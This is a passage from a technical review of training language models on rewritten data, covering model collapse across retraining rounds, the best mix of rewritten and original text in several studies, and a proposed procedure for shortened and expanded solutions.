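The researchers tested this on ten kinds of small model that generate points in two dimensions. For nine of them, the forecast risk of losing the core differed from the observed risk by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth, the error was 16.4 percentage points. That model produced more and more stray points over the rounds, so its behaviour in one round did not predict its behaviour in the sixth well.

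Image models were also trained on a mixture of T-shirts and bags, with 128 images per round, 72 of them fresh. In one test, noise was added to the generated images' internal codes before each retraining. After six rounds, a classifier labelled slightly more than the original 20% of outputs as bags. But the share of typical bags had fallen to 57% of its starting value, compared with 82% without the noise. The overall share of bags held steady because the classifier was also labelling T-shirts that had become somewhat bag-like as bags.

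Zhang and colleagues didn't test language models, and methods of solving a problem are harder to count than bags. The distinction between a group and its core still suggests comparing the solutions as well as counting the problems, because a dataset can keep its quota of hard problems while the solutions lose the difficult steps that made those problems worth including.

### Loops that repeatedly shorten text

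A developer might want to shorten in several rounds because each round reduces the compute needed for the next. If a student copies its training data exactly, two rounds of keeping the shortest of 16 solutions have the same effect as one round of keeping the shortest of 256, but require only 32 samples per question. Munkhbat and colleagues found that the reduction in length grew with the logarithm of the number of samples, so a second round could in principle double the reduction.

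The loss of methods would compound in the same way, so mild selection in each round can have a severe effect over several rounds. If A is always the shortest method and starts at 60% of solutions, keeping the shorter of two solutions raises its share to 84%. A second round raises it to 97.4% and a third to 99.9%, the same result as keeping the shortest of eight once.

When Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini repeatedly simplify a single solution, the text stopped shrinking after about four rounds and grew again in the eighth. Repeated paraphrasing can instead produce two-step cycles, and Wang and colleagues found similar cycles in polishing, clarification, translation and changes of formality. They attribute the cycles to tasks that a model can easily undo. Shortening is harder to undo because the short text may lack the information needed to restore the long one. A plateau is therefore more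 likely than a cycle, although Wang and colleagues didn't test shortening.

The evidence on retraining is less direct. CRISP resembles a retraining loop because it repeatedly updates its concise teacher from the student, but its accuracy scores and token counts can't show whether rare solution methods disappeared. Shumailov, Gerstgrasser and Zhang and their colleagues retrained models repeatedly but didn't ask for shorter outputs. Qiao and colleagues trained on summaries, but they tracked performance on other topics instead of tracking length.

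In the missing experiment, researchers would shorten a set of solutions, train a student on them, have the student solve the same problems again, and repeat this for several rounds. They would run a second loop without shortening, to separate the effect of length from that of retraining. In a third, they would shorten the original solutions again in every round, so that omissions in one version couldn't carry over directly into the next. In each round, they would count the solution methods and measure pass@k on problems outside the training set, along with length and accuracy.

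## Mixing rewritten data with the originals

The safest policy is to keep every original output and choose the share of rewritten text by experiment. When researchers have compared several shares, a mixture has usually beaten either the originals or the rewrites alone. But the best share of rewritten text has varied from about an eighth of the data to more than two-thirds.

The largest tests come from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict billions of tokens of mostly web text. In these tests, a model rephrases web pages instead of solutions. The main lesson is that the originals contain something the rewrites lack, which probably also holds for shortened and expanded solutions.

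The percentages may not carry over to shortened and expanded rewrites. A student model copies the lengths of its training solutions, so a larger share of shortened versions also makes its answers shorter, unless length labels distinguish them from the originals. Some originals are also poor training targets. Mendes and colleagues found that fine-tuning on unchanged expert solutions made their student worse, so with expanded data the best share of originals could be zero.

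### Rephrased pages and generated textbooks

*Demystifying Synthetic Data*, by a different Kang from the one behind C3oT, is the largest of these studies. The researchers trained models on up to 200 billion tokens, of which none, 33%, 67% or all were model-written. Some of the model-written text was web pages rephrased as encyclopedia articles or as questions and answers, and the rest was textbook chapters written from outlines. The researchers then measured how well each model predicted natural text from 15 other sources.

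Mixtures with 33% and 67% rephrased pages worked about equally well in models with 1 billion parameters. For textbooks, the 33% mixture was much better. It overtook web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, while the 67% mixture stayed behind web text.

In a finer search with about 400 smaller models, the best share of encyclopedia-style text was near 30%. The best share of question-and-answer text fell from about 50% to 30% as models and datasets grew, and for textbooks it was often below 5% in the smaller runs. The search tested 20% and 50% but nothing in between, so 30% is an estimate.

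The web text in this study was unfiltered, so rephrasing also cleaned it up. In one example, a product page for a car part that repeated its title three times became a tidy article. Verified solutions contain less clutter, so rewriting them may help less.

Kang and colleagues refer to a shrinking range of word sequences, but their analysis counted only single tokens. The model-written text had a slightly narrower range of tokens than the web text. The web text matched the test texts most closely, yet it didn't produce the best models. The study therefore shows that rephrased text didn't harm prediction, but it doesn't show that the rephrased text kept rare phrases, topics or arguments.

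According to Ott, one theory predicts that even 0.1% of generated text can stop a model from improving with more data. The results for rephrased pages are evidence against this prediction, at least for a single round of training.

### Mixtures compared with rewritten text alone

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, the April 2026 study behind the FinePhrase dataset, tested more prompts and rewriters. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues used small models to turn web pages into maths problems, lists of frequently asked questions (FAQs), tables with a question, or tutorials. They then trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each. The table shows average scores on 12 benchmarks.

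| Prompt | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half original |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problem | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| FAQ | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Table | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Tutorial | 12.3 | 14.3 |

The mixture scored highest with every prompt, although the difference for maths problems is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Adding the original pages helped even though they scored only 11.8 on their own, less than any of the rewritten sets.

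The researchers say that the originals mainly restored the models' grasp of everyday language. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, rose with all four prompts. But for FAQs and tutorials, the largest gain was in reading comprehension. With tutorials, the SQuAD v2 score rose from 33.9 to 45.5. GSM8K scores were low throughout and hardly changed, so the experiment provides little evidence about how mixing affects mathematical reasoning.

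The prompt mattered more than the size of the rewriter. Of eight prompts from earlier work, only one, which asks for varied questions and answers, clearly beat the best web dataset, whereas all four new prompts did. With the maths prompt, Gemma 3 rewriters led to scores of 13.8 at 270 million parameters, 15.3 at 1 billion and 14.8 at 27 billion. Kang and colleagues similarly found that an 8-billion-parameter rewriter beat a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion one was no better than the 8-billion one.

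Variety in the rewrites may have mattered more than accuracy. When asked for maths problems, Qwen3 started 76% of 10,000 outputs with the same ten characters. SmolLM2 used 1,897 different openings to Qwen3's 40, but only 57% of its equations were right, compared with 79% of Qwen3's. Models trained on SmolLM2's text still scored higher. Niklaus and colleagues credit its variety, but rigid formatting correlated only weakly with lower scores (−0.29), and SmolLM2's developers had trained it to rewrite text, which could also explain the result. A rewriter that gets 43% of its equations wrong would be a bad choice for solution data, however varied its prose.

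### Why the best share varies

The FinePhrase researchers also varied the share of rewritten text from 10% to 90% in steps of ten percentage points, keeping the total number of tokens fixed. The average score rose from 15.1 at 10% to 16.8 at 60%, then stayed level up to 90%.

This is well above the 30% in *Demystifying Synthetic Data*, probably in large part because the tests differ. Tests on natural text favour models trained on natural text, while question benchmarks favour models trained on pages rewritten as questions. Niklaus and colleagues distinguish better data from data that happens to match the benchmarks' format.

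The best share also depends on how much original text there is. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had only 164,000 web pages, or about 200 million tokens. They generated up to 32 rephrasings of each page and trained 300-million-parameter models, repeating the originals several times. With 32 rephrasings per page, the loss on new web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41, as much as it would have with 1.48 times as many original tokens. More rephrasings would probably have added little.

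In these experiments, 75% of the training text came from a stream that contained the rephrasings and one copy of each original, and the other 25% was originals only. With two rephrasings per page, originals made up nearly half of the mixed stream, so only about 40% of all training text was rephrased. With 32 rephrasings per page, about 71% was rephrased. The best share of rephrased text therefore rose as the supply of different rephrasings grew.

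Kim and colleagues increased the gain from 1.48 to 1.64 times the data by joining all the rephrasings of a page into one long document with the original at the end. In a test with two rephrasings per page, leaving out the originals removed about 70% of the improvement from this method.

Their best method split each original into pieces and inserted passages explaining how each piece led to the next, which was equivalent to having 1.80 times the data. The same method could expand expert solutions by adding missing steps between the expert's lines, keeping every word of the original. Nobody has tested this on solutions. The rewriter would still have the line that each added step must lead to, so it could still contrive a derivation to reach it.

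Three more studies give estimates. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) mixed generated documents with web text, and *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) did the same on a much smaller scale. *Knowledge Distillation for Low-Resource Open-source Text-to-SQL Model* (2026) used data that is closer to solution data, because its models translate questions into database queries that a program can check.

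| Study | Added text | Best share of added text |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Rephrased web pages | About 30% |
| Niklaus and colleagues | Pages rewritten in four formats | 60% to 90% |
| Kim and colleagues | 2 to 32 rephrasings per page | About 40% to 71% |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | Generated documents | About 12.5% with 3 billion parameters, 25% with 6 billion |
| *Contrastive Decoding* | Generated text | 30% |
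| *Text-to-SQL Model* | Generated database queries | 20% to 40% on specialised tests, 40% to 80% on standard ones |

The effect of model size is unclear. In *Continually self-improving AI*, the larger model did best with more generated text, and its optimum could be above 25%, the highest share tested. But Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated rephrased text less well. In the database study, performance dropped sharply on every test when no human-written examples remained.

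These are the best shares for one round of training. If each new model trains on the previous one's output, the originals may need a larger share. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier analyses implied.

### Leaving good text alone

Even when the share of rewritten data is fixed, developers must choose which texts to rewrite. *DataOrchestra* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to decide this for each piece of a web page, up to 1,024 tokens long. The model can drop the piece, leave it untouched or clean it. Cleaning can mean deleting junk lines, repairing the text or adding explanations, and the model writes a specific instruction for each rewrite.

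To make training examples, the researchers had a larger model propose a plan for each piece. They carried out the plan and had the same model check the result. They removed steps that damaged the text or barely changed it, and revised the instructions for rewrites that lost information or added errors.

The table compares *DataOrchestra* with two methods that rewrite everything. RePro uses a rewriter trained to be faithful to the source, and ReWire prompts the rewriter to expand the key points.

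| Training text | Average, 0.5 billion parameters | Average, 7 billion parameters | HellaSwag, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 37.6% | 44.8% | 52.6% |
| RePro | 37.8% | 43.3% | 47.4% |
| ReWire | 38.3% | 45.0% | 46.3% |
| DataOrchestra | 40.0% | 47.7% | 56.0% |

Both methods that rewrote everything lowered the HellaSwag score, which agrees with the FinePhrase result. Huang and colleagues then trained the smaller model on half rewritten and half original text. With both methods, this mixture beat the originals alone when the originals had passed a quality filter, but adding randomly chosen originals helped less reliably. The quality of the originals therefore matters as well as their share.

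The *DataOrchestra* model dropped or left untouched about 35% of the pieces. Partly for this reason, the method used 37% less compute than running every surviving piece through all three cleaning steps, and the average score was 0.4 points higher. But leaving good text alone may not explain most of the gain over the originals, because dropping the worst pieces alone raised the smaller model's average from 37.6% to 38.9%, over half of the total improvement.

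The method also gave the best average score on science questions when the researchers used it to clean mathematical web text. The equivalent for solutions would be to shorten only wordy ones and expand only those with gaps.

### Changing only a few tokens

An older method, token-level editing (ToEdit), keeps nearly all of each original text. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* after finding that generated text covered a narrower range than human text.

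In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on mixtures of human text and Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-style material written by another model. Average perplexity across 22 kinds of human text rose from about 20 with human data alone to about 50 with Cosmopedia alone. Most of the rise came when the last human text was removed, since the model trained on the mixture with the most Cosmopedia text had an average perplexity of only about 28.

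Zhu and colleagues also used perplexity under Llama-3-8B to measure how predictable each text was. The perplexity of human texts ranged from 1 to over 100, while nearly all the Cosmopedia texts were below 14. This is evidence that Cosmopedia lacks the tail of less predictable texts, but part of the difference is probably due to genre, because textbooks are more uniform than the web. Cosmopedia's texts also aren't rephrasings, so the result doesn't show how much rewriting would narrow the distribution of the source texts.

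ToEdit goes through a human text and calculates the probability of each token given the text before it:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ if P(xᵢ | x_<i) < 0.99; otherwise x′ᵢ is a new token drawn from P(· | x_<i).

The rule redraws only tokens to which the model assigns a probability of at least 0.99, so the redraw will nearly always return the same token. In the biomedical text analysed, about 27% of tokens had a probability of at least 0.9. If the method works as described, it would change fewer than 3 tokens in 1,000.

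The reported gains in general fine-tuning were only 0.25 to 0.47 points. Continued pretraining on specialised text gained up to 2.3 points, which is surprisingly large for so few changes, and some of that gain could be due to chance.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in linear regression, the error with editing never exceeds twice the first round's error, whereas it keeps growing if each round replaces all the data. The bound holds only if the edits stay limited, because editing every data point in every round would be the same as replacing the data.

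ToEdit is a poor fit for worked solutions. A good model is almost certain that "72" follows "48 plus 24 is", so ToEdit would redraw that token even though it has to stay the same. In the rare cases where it drew a different token, the solution would be wrong.

A later method, *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025), uses the same observation but leaves the text unchanged and ignores very predictable tokens during training. Models trained this way tolerated more than 2.3 times as much generated data before collapsing. This method would keep the 72 in the text, but the student would get less practice writing it.

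*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) returns to rewriting whole texts but trains the rewriter to be faithful to the originals. The researchers sorted texts into eight groups by meaning, and only 42.2% of the rephrasings made without this training stayed in the same group as their originals. The trained rewriter's texts also had a range of predictability much closer to that of human text, although a gap remained.

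### A procedure for solution data

The procedure below applies these results to shortened and expanded solutions. Most of the direct evidence comes from web text, so several steps are inferences.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep every original, even if its rewrite fails | Tested | Mixtures beat rewritten text alone in pretraining, and in C3oT for solutions |
| 2. Record the original, prompt and rewriter for each rewrite | Inference | Makes a faulty batch easy to find and replace |
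| 3. Rewrite from the original, never from a rewrite | Partly tested | Repeated paraphrasing falls into cycles, but nobody has compared the resulting students |
| 4. Vary the prompts and rewriters | Partly tested | Uniform rewrites went with weaker students, but other differences could explain this |
| 5. Leave solutions alone if they need no change | Partly tested | *DataOrchestra* did this for web text, along with other changes |
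| 6. Hold out human-written solutions for testing | Inference | A test written by the rewriter would favour its own style |
| 7. Compare several shares at equal training tokens | Tested for web text | The best share varied too much to copy from another study |

An original can be kept without training the student on it. An expert solution with large gaps, for example, can be stored as the source for new expansions and as a reference for checking them.

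The third step may shorten solutions less, because it uses a single call to the rewriter. Yan and colleagues got their shortest solutions by feeding each shortened version back to the rewriter. An alternative is to ask for several shortened versions of the original and choose among them, though selecting strongly for length also narrows the distribution.

Held-out human solutions are also useful for measuring the student's coverage, since accuracy alone can miss a loss of methods.

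For the last step, it is important to count tokens instead of examples. If a fraction f of the examples are rewrites with length ratio r, their share of the tokens is

s = f r / (f r + 1 − f).

Datasets in which half the examples are rewrites can contain very different proportions of rewritten text. With one rewrite for each original, shortened versions half as long as the originals make up 33% of the tokens, while expanded versions four times as long make up 80%.

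Training runs that use the same number of tokens can still give a model different amounts of practice on each problem. Suppose there are 1,000 problems, each with a 100-token original solution and a 50-token shortened version, and the budget is 300,000 solution tokens.

| Shortened share of tokens | Originals used, with repeats | Shortened versions used, with repeats | Times each problem appears |
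|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 0 | 3 |
| 33% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4 |
| 67% | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5 |
| 100% | 0 | 6,000 | 6 |

A student trained mostly on shortened versions gets more practice on each problem, and any gain from that practice could be mistaken for a benefit of brevity. A second comparison in which each problem appears equally often would help rule this out. Both comparisons should use length labels and repeated runs. If two mixes then perform about equally well at the same output length, the one with more original text is the more cautious choice, because it depends less on what the rewriter kept.
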